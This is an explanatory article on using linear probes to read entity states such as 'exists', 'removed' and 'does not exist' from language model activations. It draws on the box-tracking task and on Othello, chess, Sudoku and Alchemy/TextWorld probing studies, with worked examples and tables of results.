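# Linear probes for entity state tracking in language models: reading "exists", "removed" and "does not exist" from hidden activations

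## Entities, states and linear probes

Entity tracking is the ability to follow how the things described in a text, called entities, change as the text progresses. An entity's state is whatever is true of it at a given point in the text, whether or not any sentence states it. For example, if a character takes the only item out of a drawer, the drawer is then empty, even if the story doesn't say so. To find out whether a model's internal activity carries these states, researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the state from the numbers the model computes for a word. Much of the work uses small artificial worlds, because a program can work out the correct state after every sentence and label the text without a human annotator.

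### The box task

One commonly used setup has seven boxes, numbered 0 to 6, and a stock of everyday objects. Each text first describes where everything is, then gives operation phrases, which are sentences that change the boxes' contents, and ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "Box 1 contains the", for the model to complete. A PUT phrase adds a new object to a box, a REMOVE phrase takes an object out, and a MOVE phrase transfers an object from one box to another.

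Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, illustrate the task with a text that starts with an apple in Box 0, a peach in Box 1, and a clock and a jar in Box 2. Boxes 3 to 6 hold a television, a brain, a book and a pin, and nothing happens to them. Three operation phrases follow, and a reader with a pencil can fill in the rest:

| Box | At the start | After "Put the watch into Box 1" | After "Remove the jar from Box 2" | After "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" |
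|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | apple | apple | apple | (empty) |
| 1 | peach | peach, watch | peach, watch | peach, watch, apple |
| 2 | clock, jar | clock, jar | clock | clock |

The correct completion for Box 1 is the peach, the watch and the apple, in any order. Each comes from a different part of the text. Box 0 is empty at the end, but the text never uses the word "empty". The clock is alone in Box 2, although the only sentence that mentions the clock puts it beside a jar. The text mentions the jar twice, both times together with Box 2, so a system that only collected the nouns near "Box 2" would wrongly list the jar.

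Two distinctions in this example matter for everything that follows. The contents of all seven boxes make up the global state; the contents of the one box in the question make up the local state, and a model could answer correctly while working out only the local one. The other distinction concerns the unit of labelling. Tang and colleagues use 100 objects and seven boxes, which gives 700 object-box pairs, and at any point in the text each pair has a condition of its own. The apple has left Box 0, is now in Box 1, and never had anything to do with Box 5. (Their three-way probe gives these conditions the labels "removed", "exists" and "does not exist".)

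The idea behind the task is older than language models. Since Lauri Karttunen's work in the late 1960s, linguists have used the term "discourse referents" for the items that a text introduces and can later refer to again. Irene Heim, Hans Kamp and others built theories in which the meaning of a sentence is the change it makes to what a listener knows. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) applies this idea to language models. It defines an information state as the set of all situations compatible with the text so far, which each new sentence updates. If a chest contains only a key and somebody picks up the key, the chest is empty in every remaining situation. In the box task, the opening description leaves no uncertainty, so the set always has exactly one member.

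### How well models do it

Kim and Schuster (2023) built the box benchmark in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* because models could take shortcuts on earlier test material. In a dataset about beakers of coloured liquid, for instance, the word "drain" alone is enough to predict that a beaker ends up empty, whatever it held before. The box benchmark has no such operation. It consists of 2,200 randomly generated scenarios, each with a starting arrangement and twelve valid operations. The objects come from a list of 100 nouns for things that could plausibly fit in a box, and each box holds at most three objects. Each scenario includes a question about every box at the start and after each operation, for a total of 91 questions.

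They report accuracy by the number of operations that touched the box in question. This breakdown matters because a model can answer correctly about an untouched box by copying from the opening description, so a single average can hide failures to track changes. In a later paper by the same two researchers and Shubham Toshniwal, the original Llama 7B model scored 97.9% on untouched boxes and 4.3% on boxes that at least one operation had changed.

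In 2023 most models, including GPT-3 and Flan-T5, largely repeated the starting contents. The exception was the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003, which still gave the full correct contents in more than a quarter of cases after seven operations. Kim and Schuster compared it with related models and found that those trained on large amounts of program code, including one with no additional training on human feedback, did better than those trained mainly on text. They suggested that training on code helps because programming requires keeping track of what each variable holds. However, OpenAI had disclosed little about how these models differed, so the comparison could not isolate the cause.

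*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) later tested the suggestion on pairs of open models, each a base model and the same model after further training on code. Code training helped clearly in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 pairs and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek pair, but only slightly in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 pair. Further training on mathematics brought no consistent gain, though one of the mathematics datasets was far smaller than the code datasets, which weakens the comparison. The best model in the study, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama with instruction tuning, scored 64.9% on boxes affected by at least one operation.

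Entity tracking may not require training on code. Kim and Schuster found that T5, a small model trained mainly on text, became nearly perfect at the basic task after they fine-tuned it on examples, whereas the same network with random starting weights mostly learned to answer that the box was empty. In August 2026, Drożdż and Heilbron made a stronger case against the need for code in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*. They regard the box task as closer to executing a program than to reading, so they use short stories in which someone might tidy a room, move a postcard from a drawer to a box and find a letter. The model doesn't have to write an answer. The researchers give it two continuations, only one of which is consistent with where the object now is, and check which one it assigns the higher probability.

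On this test, the Pythia model with 410 million parameters already matched human readers. Accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, to 89.6% at 12 billion. The human participants had 40 seconds to read and 15 to respond. They averaged 79.3% when choosing between two options and 75.3% when they had to supply the answer.

These percentages are not comparable with those from the boxes task. Choosing between two continuations is much easier than listing the exact contents of a container, and the choice depends on where one object went, so no story includes an object that is simply gone. Some items can also be passed without tracking. In one of the simplest, the wrong continuation takes a photo out of a drawer that the story has never mentioned, so a model could pass by preferring containers already in the text. Harder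 items do use an object's former location as the wrong answer. Drożdż and Heilbron point out that Pythia's training data included some code, so their result suggests that tracking needs less code and a smaller model than it had seemed to, but does not show that a model can do it without any code in its training data.

Tang and colleagues report accuracy figures for Llama-3.1-70B, one of the models that researchers have probed on the box task. With two worked examples in the prompt, the model gives exactly the right contents in 91.3% of cases after one operation on the queried box and in 57.3% after seven. The decline is uneven, with accuracy at 73.7% after two operations and 69.4% after five. When the model continues the text with no examples or instruction, its accuracy after one operation is only 28.8%.

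CodeLlama-13B, the smaller model on which Tang and colleagues ran most of their experiments, does far worse. With no examples, it gets 5.1% right after one operation, or 12.6% excluding empty boxes, for which it rarely produces the word "nothing". Most of its errors follow a pattern. On texts with a single REMOVE phrase and something left in the queried box, its first predicted word names a correct object 84% of the time, but its complete answer is right only 32% of the time, often because it still includes the removed object. For most of their experiments, the researchers therefore kept only texts on which the first word was right. The probe results largely describe a model that can only partly do the task.

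Current frontier models are well past this level. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state tracking by the kind of update and tests Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6. All of them do well when each update gives a variable a new value outright. They fall to chance, at lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, when an update depends on the current value (add 5 to x) or swaps two variables. The basic box task is one of the easier kinds under this classification, since every phrase gives the object and its destination.

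### What there is to read inside a model

Accuracy alone does not show how a model arrives at an answer. A model could keep a running record of all seven boxes, or it could search back through the text once it reaches the question, and give the same answer either way. Distinguishing the two requires examining the intermediate computation, which has a convenient form in transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models.

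The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the models that Tang and colleagues study, each of the 100 object names is a single token. The model assigns every token a vector, that is, a list of numbers, typically several thousand of them. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, some dozens deep. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field, each layer adds to the vectors it receives. Leaving out a rescaling step, the rule for layer ℓ is

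h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms each token's vector separately. Each layer adds to a running total called the residual stream, so the vector at a given layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. In a probing study, researchers choose a token and a layer and take the residual stream's value there, which is an activation vector.

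In CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, attention covers only the current token and those before it. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the vector at "jar" can include information from "Remove" and from the opening description, where the jar shared Box 2 with the clock, but not from the "2" that follows. The vector at "2" can include information from the whole phrase. Tang and colleagues therefore rewrote the benchmark's descriptions so that the box number always comes after the object, changing "Box 1 contains the apple" to "The apple is in Box 1". The change also stops a model from answering "Box 1 contains the" by copying whatever followed the same words earlier.

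### The linear probe

Write h for an activation vector. A linear probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b).

W is a table of weights with one row for each label, and b holds one constant per label. The probe scores each label by multiplying each number in the label's row of W by the matching number in h, then adding up the products and the label's constant in b. The softmax function turns these scores into positive probabilities that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

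Suppose the vectors had only two numbers and the probe had to decide whether the watch is in Box 1. Let the row for "in" be (1, 0) with constant 0, and the row for "not in" be (−1, 1) with constant 0.5. For the activation h = (2, 1) the scores are

- in: 1×2 + 0×1 + 0 = 2
- not in: −1×2 + 1×1 + 0.5 = −0.5

The softmax gives "in" a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 0.61), or about 0.92. For h = (−1, 1), the scores are −1 and 2.5, and the probability of "in" drops to about 0.03. The two scores are equal on the straight line 2h₁ − h₂ = 0.5, and the probe predicts "in" on one side and "not in" on the other. When each vector has several thousand numbers, the line becomes a flat surface of higher dimension. Adding a third label adds a third row to W, and the method otherwise stays the same.

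To train the probe, the researcher runs the language model over many labelled texts, stores the activation vectors, and adjusts W and b to reduce the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. For the vector (2, 1) in the example, −log p is 0.08 if the watch is in Box 1 and 2.58 if it is not. The language model's own weights do not change. The researcher then tests whether the trained probe gives the correct labels for texts not used in training.

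The method's name comes from Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the successive layers of a network to see how well each layer separated the classes, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). The probe is kept simple because a large network trained on the same vectors might solve the task by itself, and its success would then be weak evidence about the language model. However, a linear probe can miss information that is there. If "in" corresponded to the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and "not in" to (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the label would depend on whether the two signs agree, but no straight line would separate the two groups. The survey also concludes that a failed linear probe does not show that the information is absent.

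### Readable, computed, used

A successful probe also shows less than it seems to. For example, the claim that a model "knows" the jar has left Box 2 could mean at least three things, each requiring different evidence.

It may mean that the state is readable, in the sense that a probe can recover the right label on new texts from the vector at a certain token and layer. High accuracy on those texts shows this directly, provided that always giving the most common label would score lower.

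High probe accuracy may mean that the model computed the state, combining separate pieces of information in its layers into "the jar is no longer in Box 2". Accuracy alone does not establish this, because the probe can do the combining. Suppose the vector at "2" in the REMOVE phrase carries only traces of three recent words, "Remove", "jar" and "2", and each adds 1 to the probe's score. A linear probe with a threshold of 2.5 would output "removed" exactly when all three are present. It would be right every time, even though the model had only carried forward the last few words. The claim that the model computed the state is more credible when the label depends on several distant sentences, or when the probe clearly beats a classifier given only the text. Such evidence made Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in a board game, influential.

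Or it may mean that the model uses the state to choose its next words. Showing this requires an intervention, because a model may compute something that no later layer uses. The experimenter changes the activation to erase or reverse the state, then checks whether the output changes as it should. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits a 2021 method, amnesic probing, with making this point explicit. Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed the information that a probe had found and measured the effect on the model's behaviour. They found that how well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the model's task depended on it.

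*From Representation to Readout* (2026), a study of the traces that training texts leave in a model, measures the information in an activation separately from what the model's output step extracts from it. The first score is how much better a linear probe predicts the next token from the activation than a baseline that cannot see it. The second is how much the output step extracts from the same vector. If the probe's score is higher, the vector holds information that has not yet reached the output. Extraction by the output step is a weaker sense of "used" than an intervention tests, since a later layer may still use information that the output step would miss at that point.

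A model could also rely on a state that a linear probe cannot read, such as one stored in the sign-matching form above. Tang and colleagues treat their probe results as only correlational evidence, and they then altered the activations. At one of the two tokens where their probe could read that an object had been removed, erasing the signal did not bring the object back into the model's answer.

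## Choosing which states to label: the evidence from Othello-GPT and other game models

The choice of labels can determine whether a probe succeeds. In the best-known case, two groups probed Othello-GPT for the contents of the game board. The first group labelled the discs by colour and concluded that linear probes fail, but linear probes were almost perfect when the second group labelled the discs by owner.

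### A network trained on moves alone

Othello is played on an eight-by-eight board and starts with four discs in the centre. Two players take turns placing discs, black first, and each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore change squares far from the one played, and a disc may change colour many times, but an occupied square never becomes empty.

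Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has eight layers and activation vectors of 512 numbers. Each game is a list of squares, with one token per move. The network was trained only to predict the next move, without being given the rules or told that there was a board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorization does not explain this, because a second copy, trained on games that never began with C5 (one of the four possible opening moves), predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time on games it had not seen.

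The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, using labels from a program that replayed the moves. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares. Always answering "empty" would be wrong on about 47%, but linear probes on an untrained network already reduced the error to about 27%. A probe with one extra layer, which can compute non-linear functions, had an error of 1.7% on the trained network and only about 25% on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but in an essentially non-linear form.

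Average accuracy doesn't show where the linear probes went wrong. A probe that always distinguished empty squares from occupied ones but guessed the colour at random would be right on the roughly 53% of squares that are empty and on half of the remaining 47%, or about 76% overall. The linear probes scored between 77% and 80%, and replications have put the figure nearer 75%. These probes therefore seem to have learned to detect occupied squares but almost nothing about colour.

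### Black and white, or mine and yours

The explanation began with a neuron in layer 5, which Nanda describes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. It responded on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. Black usually plays the odd moves and white the even ones, so in both cases D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held a disc belonging to the player about to move. Nanda trained one linear probe on positions with black to move and another on positions with white to move. Both were nearly perfect, and the direction that meant "black" in one was almost exactly the direction that meant "white" in the other.

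To see why a linear probe failed on the original labels, let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then the product m × t, where 1 means black and −1 means white.

| | Mover's disc (m = 1) | Opponent's disc (m = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Black to move (t = 1) | black | white |
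| White to move (t = −1) | white | black |

Suppose the activation carries m and t as two separate numbers. Colour then depends on whether their signs agree, like the sign-matching labels that no straight line could separate in the earlier example. A linear probe for colour computes am + bt + k, and needs a positive result for black and a negative one for white. The two black cells require

- a + b + k > 0
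- −a − b + k > 0

and adding these gives k > 0. The two white cells require

- a − b + k < 0
- −a + b + k < 0

and adding these gives k < 0. No choice of weights satisfies all four conditions. The owner of the disc, by contrast, is just m, so a probe for "mine" can set a = 1 and ignore everything else.

A probe with an extra layer avoids the contradiction because it can compute the absolute value of m + t, which is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ. Subtracting 1 gives a number whose sign is the colour. Nanda suspected that the successful non-linear probe had learned something like this. If so, the probe had done part of the computation that Li and colleagues credited to the network. The two sets of labels carry the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is, but the colour labels require the probe to do more calculation.

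Ownership is also more useful than colour for choosing a move. If every disc changes colour and the turn changes too, the legal moves stay the same, so one procedure can serve both players. This seems obvious only in hindsight. Nanda reports that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted a linear representation underneath the non-linear probe, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original study, expected a truly non-linear one.

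In a systematic follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". The probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 61.8% for picking the most common label for each square at each point in the game.

### What becomes readable, and where

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained another eight-layer network of the same design and compared the two sets of labels at every layer. The table shows their linear results, in per cent, and the accuracy of Li and colleagues' non-linear probe on the original network.

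| Layer | Linear: black, white, empty | Non-linear: black, white, empty | Linear: mine, yours, empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 88.7 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 95.2 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 75.7 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 75.6 | 97.6 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 75.4 | 98.2 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 95.4 | 99.5 |

The linear probe's accuracy rises through the first six layers with ownership labels but does not improve with depth with colour labels. A researcher who saw only the colour results might conclude that the later layers add no information about the board. The linear probe with ownership labels also matches or beats the nonlinear probe with colour labels, although small differences between two separately trained networks mean little.

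Unlike the other two labels, "empty" depends only on which squares have been named in the move list. Each token names a square, and a square stays occupied once somebody has played there, so "empty" means that the square's name has not yet appeared. Nanda and colleagues took the vector that each first-layer attention head writes to later positions after a given move, and compared it with the probe's "empty" direction for the same square. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.862. The heads therefore record that a square has been played, and the probe detects "empty" from the absence of that signal. Accuracy at telling empty from occupied squares rose from 76.8% before the first attention step to 98.9% after it. A high score on "empty" is weak evidence that a network simulates the game, since a linear classifier given only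 the list of moves could do the same.

Ownership takes longer to compute because it depends on which discs later moves have flipped. Many attention heads attend only to the mover's own past moves or only to the opponent's, alternating between them as the turn changes. In the network that Hazineh and colleagues examined, nearly every head in layers 3 and 4 fell into one of these two groups.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found the same division in their probe, which they built from one vector for each square and one for each label instead of learning 192 unrelated directions. The probe reached 99% accuracy when the label vectors had at least two dimensions. The main axis among the label vectors separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the second separates the mover's discs from the opponent's.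 The three-way label combines these two distinctions, one of which the network computes almost immediately.

Nanda and colleagues also tried labelling change, by training a linear probe to identify the discs that the latest move had flipped. Few discs flip on any one move, so a probe could score well on accuracy by always answering "not flipped". They therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most of the flipped discs and raises few false alarms. It rose from 74.8% at the first layer to 97.1% at the sixth. A linear probe can thus read both the current board and the latest change to it from the network's activations. The network cannot be updating the board one move at a time, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has only eight layers.

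### Editing the board

Both groups tested whether the network uses the board state that their probes decode. They altered the activations so that the probe decoded a different board, then checked whether the network's predicted moves were legal on that board. If the new board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them as errors.

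Li and colleagues adjusted the activation in many small steps, each chosen to bring the non-linear probe's prediction closer to the desired board, and repeated this at each layer from the fourth to the last. The edit reduced the average number of errors in the network's moves, judged against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that no legal game could produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, a drop that is hard to explain if the network had only stored common sequences.

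Linear probes make the edit much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream at each layer. Changing a disc's owner cut errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc cut them from 2.73 to 0.02. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for a disc that had just changed colour also worked, though less well, reducing errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

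The first group's edits worked even though their probe labelled discs as black or white, while the network appears to represent them as belonging to the current player or the opponent. The turn is fixed at any given move, so changing a disc's colour also changes its owner. A successful intervention shows that the researcher has altered something the network uses, but the network may represent it differently from the probe's labels.

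Later layers do seem to process the board in terms of ownership. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to predict each neuron's activity with a short decision tree. The tree could use whether a square was mine, yours or empty, which square the last move had filled and which discs it had flipped. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activity. Many of these neurons respond to a specific pattern that makes a move legal, such as a diagonal line of opposing discs with one of the mover's own at the end.

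The network seems to have more than one way to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete, correct board. By then most squares are full and most of the empty ones are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board in these late positions still changed its predictions as intended, which suggests that it uses the board and the simpler rule together.

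### Smaller and larger networks

Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks, down to one layer with one attention head. Even the smallest chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read the board from its activations about as well as from the first layer of the larger networks. Editing the board representation in a four-layer network with one head changed its predictions to match, but the same kind of edit did not work in a one-layer network.

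In the eight-layer network, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect, although probe accuracy was at or near its peak there. The researchers suggest that the network has already used the board information by that stage. These comparisons average over only 50 games, but they give a reason not to choose a layer by probe accuracy alone.

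In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven models on Othello, from GPT-2 to 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on all the synthetic games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. With fewer games, models already trained on language often did worse than those that weren't. With 200,000 games, for example, Flan-T5 erred 45.0% of the time if it started from its language-trained weights and 21.2% if it did not.

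Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's, instead of training board probes. After mapping, the average cosine similarity on synthetic games was between 0.73 and 0.97, depending on the pair of models and the method. They regard this as stronger evidence for a shared board representation than probing had provided. However, the models in this comparison were trained on only 20,000 games and still made illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time on synthetic data. Two such models could have similar activations because both encode which moves have been played, even if neither represents the board. The method also cannot show whether the models represent colour or ownership, since it doesn't test for either.

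### Chess, where squares become empty again

Othello cannot show how a network represents a removed piece, because pieces never leave the board. In chess, every ordinary move empties the square the piece came from, and a captured piece is removed permanently. The opening move "e4" puts a pawn on e4 and leaves e2 empty, but the notation does not mention e2. A reader has to infer that e2 is empty, much as a reader of the box task has to infer that Box 0 is empty after the apple moves.

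Karvonen's *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* studies networks that learn to predict chess games one character at a time. A linear probe sorts each square into 13 classes, one for each kind of white or black piece and one for blank. The probe reached 86% accuracy when Karvonen trained it at every move with the labels "white" and "black", and 99.2% when the training positions all had the same player to move.

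Karvonen got this improvement without renaming any labels. One set of probes read the activation at the full stop after each move number, where the network is about to predict white's move, and Karvonen trained a separate set for black. If white is always about to move, "white" and "mine" mean the same thing, so selecting these positions has the same effect as relabelling. The meaning of a probe's labels therefore depends partly on the tokens at which the researcher applies the probe.

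*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports a larger set of experiments, which used 16 million games between human players. The best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly in a 16-layer network and 99.1% in an 8-layer one, compared with about 75% in untrained networks. Accuracy peaked at layer 12 of 16 and layer 6 of 8, so the deeper network took twice as many layers to compute the board state. Karvonen also used the probes to delete pieces from the network's internal representation of the board, with considerable success.

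These results show that a linear probe can read the state of squares that fill and empty repeatedly. But the "blank" label covers both squares that a piece has just left and squares that have been empty all game, so the probe could get the same score whether or not the network distinguishes them.

### The same moves under different rules

The correct label also depends on which rules the network is applying. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of Othello variants that share the same move notation. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. The same list of moves can be legal in both NoMidFlip and classic Othello but lead to different boards. Another variant, DelFlank, removes trapped discs instead of flipping them, so their squares do become empty again.

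Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked in every variant, and the networks reused much of the same representation across games. Chawla and colleagues used the directions from a probe trained on one game to edit the board in another, and these edits worked almost as well as edits made with that game's own probe. This held even for classic Othello and DelFlank, where the two probes' directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.67.

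The two mixtures differed in how the network treated a list of moves that fitted both games. With classic Othello and NoMidFlip, the moves in many games fit both sets of rules for a long time. The network used largely the same board representation for both games and added information about the squares on which they disagreed. In layers 1 to 4, a probe for which game was being played did no better than a baseline that used only the moves, but from layer 5 it was about 90% accurate. Pushing the layer-5 activation towards NoMidFlip made the network favour moves that are legal in that game.

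With classic Othello and DelFlank, long ambiguous games almost never occur in training, and the network settled on the classic rules early. On these games, probes for the classic board were about 99% accurate at layer 5, while probes for the DelFlank board, which do well on ordinary DelFlank games, fell to about 67%. A researcher with only the DelFlank labels might conclude that the network had stopped tracking the board, when it was tracking the classic board.

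### Sudoku: facts about rows instead of cells

In all the board games discussed so far, each label describes one square. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found a case where labelling single squares is wrong. They trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to Sudoku, in which each row, column and three-by-three box of a nine-by-nine grid must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. The network solved 97.5% of unseen puzzles. They probed it at the token that marks the end of the given digits, before it had filled in anything.

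Probes for the digit in each cell never exceeded 80% accuracy, even though each input token contained a cell and its digit. Probes for whether a digit could still go in a given cell identified the full set of possible digits without error in layers 4 to 6. Probes for whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box also made no errors in those layers, and they stayed accurate through the last layer.

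Arithmetic explains the difference. Let r, c and b each be 1 if the digit 5 is already in a cell's row, column or box, and 0 if not. An empty cell can take a 5 only when r + c + b = 0, and a linear probe can test that with a single threshold. But the three numbers are not enough to determine what the cell contains. For example, if the top-left cell does not hold a 5 but its row, column and box each have one, all three numbers are still 1.

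The probe directions fit this account. For a fixed digit, the directions for two cells with no row, column or box in common were almost at right angles. The average cosine similarity was about 0.33 for cells that shared one of these and 0.65 for cells that shared two. Kniazev and Fijalkow edited the row, column and box directions to indicate that a digit was already present where the network was about to place it, and this changed the network's top prediction in 99% of cases.

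The exact accuracy of the same row, column and box probes fell towards zero on later steps of the solution, because the mix of labels had shifted. The probes' directions were still good, since they ranked cases where the digit was present above cases where it was absent almost perfectly. But the cut-off was now wrong, because it came from grids with many digits missing, and near the end of a puzzle almost every digit is present in almost every group.

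### Labels that depend on the past

A researcher may want to know how a board state came about as well as what it is. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tested whether Othello-GPT's activations show that a move broke the rules. They took a sequence of legal moves and changed only the last one, so that it landed on an occupied square, trapped no opposing disc, or would have been legal only for the other player. A linear probe for illegal moves ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 94% of the time. It sorted moves into legal ones and the three kinds of violation with 77.6% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

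Moves onto occupied squares were the hardest to identify, with an F1 score of 0.64, even though a board probe at the same layer was about 99.4% accurate and occupied squares were the easiest for it to read. A possible reason, which Cao and colleagues do not test, is that the probe reads the activation after the move, when the square is occupied whether or not the move was legal. The board no longer shows what was there before.

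When a player has no legal move, the other player moves again, but the list of moves does not mark the pass. Cao and colleagues therefore replay the game to determine whose turn it is. Counting odd and even moves instead would swap the labels "mine" and "yours" on every occupied square from that point until another pass.

### Two labels or three for an object and a box

The simplest label for the box task would be a yes or no for whether the object is in the box. "No" would then cover both a jar that somebody took out of Box 2 and a jar that was never there. Whether that matters depends on how the model stores the two cases.

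Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one number h in the activation is 0 if the object has never been in the box, 1 if it is there now and 2 if somebody has removed it. A yes-or-no linear probe has to put "yes" on one side of a single threshold, and no threshold separates 1 from both 0 and 2. A three-way linear probe can do it with these scores:

- does not exist: 0
- exists: h − 0.5
- removed: 2h − 2

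The highest score goes to "does not exist" at h = 0, "exists" at h = 1 and "removed" at h = 2. The yes-or-no probe would fail here even though the state is linearly readable, just as the black-and-white probe failed on Othello. If the model stores the two kinds of absence in the same way, the three-way probe will confuse "removed" with "does not exist", and the researcher will see this in its errors. Adding the three-way probe's probabilities for "removed" and "does not exist" also gives the probability of "no".

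The extra label makes an average score harder to interpret. In the example with the apple, the jar and the watch, the final state has eight object-box pairs that exist and two that are removed (the jar from Box 2 and the apple from Box 0). The other 690 of the 700 possible pairs do not exist. A probe that labeled both removed pairs "does not exist" and every other pair correctly would score 99.7%. It would still fail completely on the distinction the third label was meant to test, so the score for each label matters more than the average.

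The games give a reason to try three labels, but they do not show that language models use them. None of these board probes had a label for "removed". Discs never leave the board in classic Othello, and in chess and DelFlank one label covers every kind of empty square. "Removed" could also describe either what the current phrase does, as "flipped" does for the latest Othello move, or everything that has happened to the pair so far. Probes can read both the latest change and the resulting board from Othello-GPT, so if a probe succeeds with one meaning of "removed", the other still needs to be tested.

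## Choosing which tokens to read

Once the labels are settled, the researcher must choose which vectors the probe will read. In Othello-GPT, each move is a single token, and the vector at the latest move can reflect every move so far. A sentence spans many tokens, so after "Remove the jar from Box 2", information about the jar could be at "jar", at "2", at the full stop or at some other mention. A probe that reads the wrong token may fail even though the model encodes the information at another token.

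### Beakers and rooms

Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas were the first to face this choice with text, in a 2021 paper that applied the idea of information states to language models. (A different Li led the Othello study.) They used BART and T5, two small models, each with an encoder that turns the input into one vector per token and a decoder that writes a continuation from those vectors. They fine-tuned both models to continue the texts described below, then froze the weights and trained probes on the encoder's vectors.

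The texts came from two sources, Alchemy and TextWorld. In Alchemy, a fixed description gives the contents of seven beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green"), and instructions written by people then drain, pour or mix them. The full state is always known. TextWorld generates simple text games in which a player walks through rooms, opens containers and moves objects. Some facts remain unknown because the player has not yet explored the whole house.

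The probe judges one proposition at a time, such as "the chest is open", and has three parts:

- The proposition embedder writes the proposition as a sentence, runs it through the same encoder and averages the resulting vectors into one vector, e.
- The localizer selects tokens in the text, such as every mention of the chest, and averages their vectors into h.
- The classifier compares the two. In TextWorld it computes eᵀWh + b with separate weights for "true", "false" and "unknown", and picks the highest score.

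For a given proposition, each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so this is still a linear probe. In Alchemy, a beaker has only one set of contents at a time, so the classifier compares Wh + b with the vector for each possible set of contents and labels the best match true and the rest false.

Li and colleagues counted an entity as correct only if the probe got every fact about it right, and a state as correct only if the probe got every entity right. The table gives both scores as percentages. The localizer here averages over the opening description of the beaker in Alchemy and over all mentions of the entity in TextWorld.

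| | Alchemy: entities | Alchemy: whole states | TextWorld: entities | TextWorld: whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5 without fine-tuning | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assume no change | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

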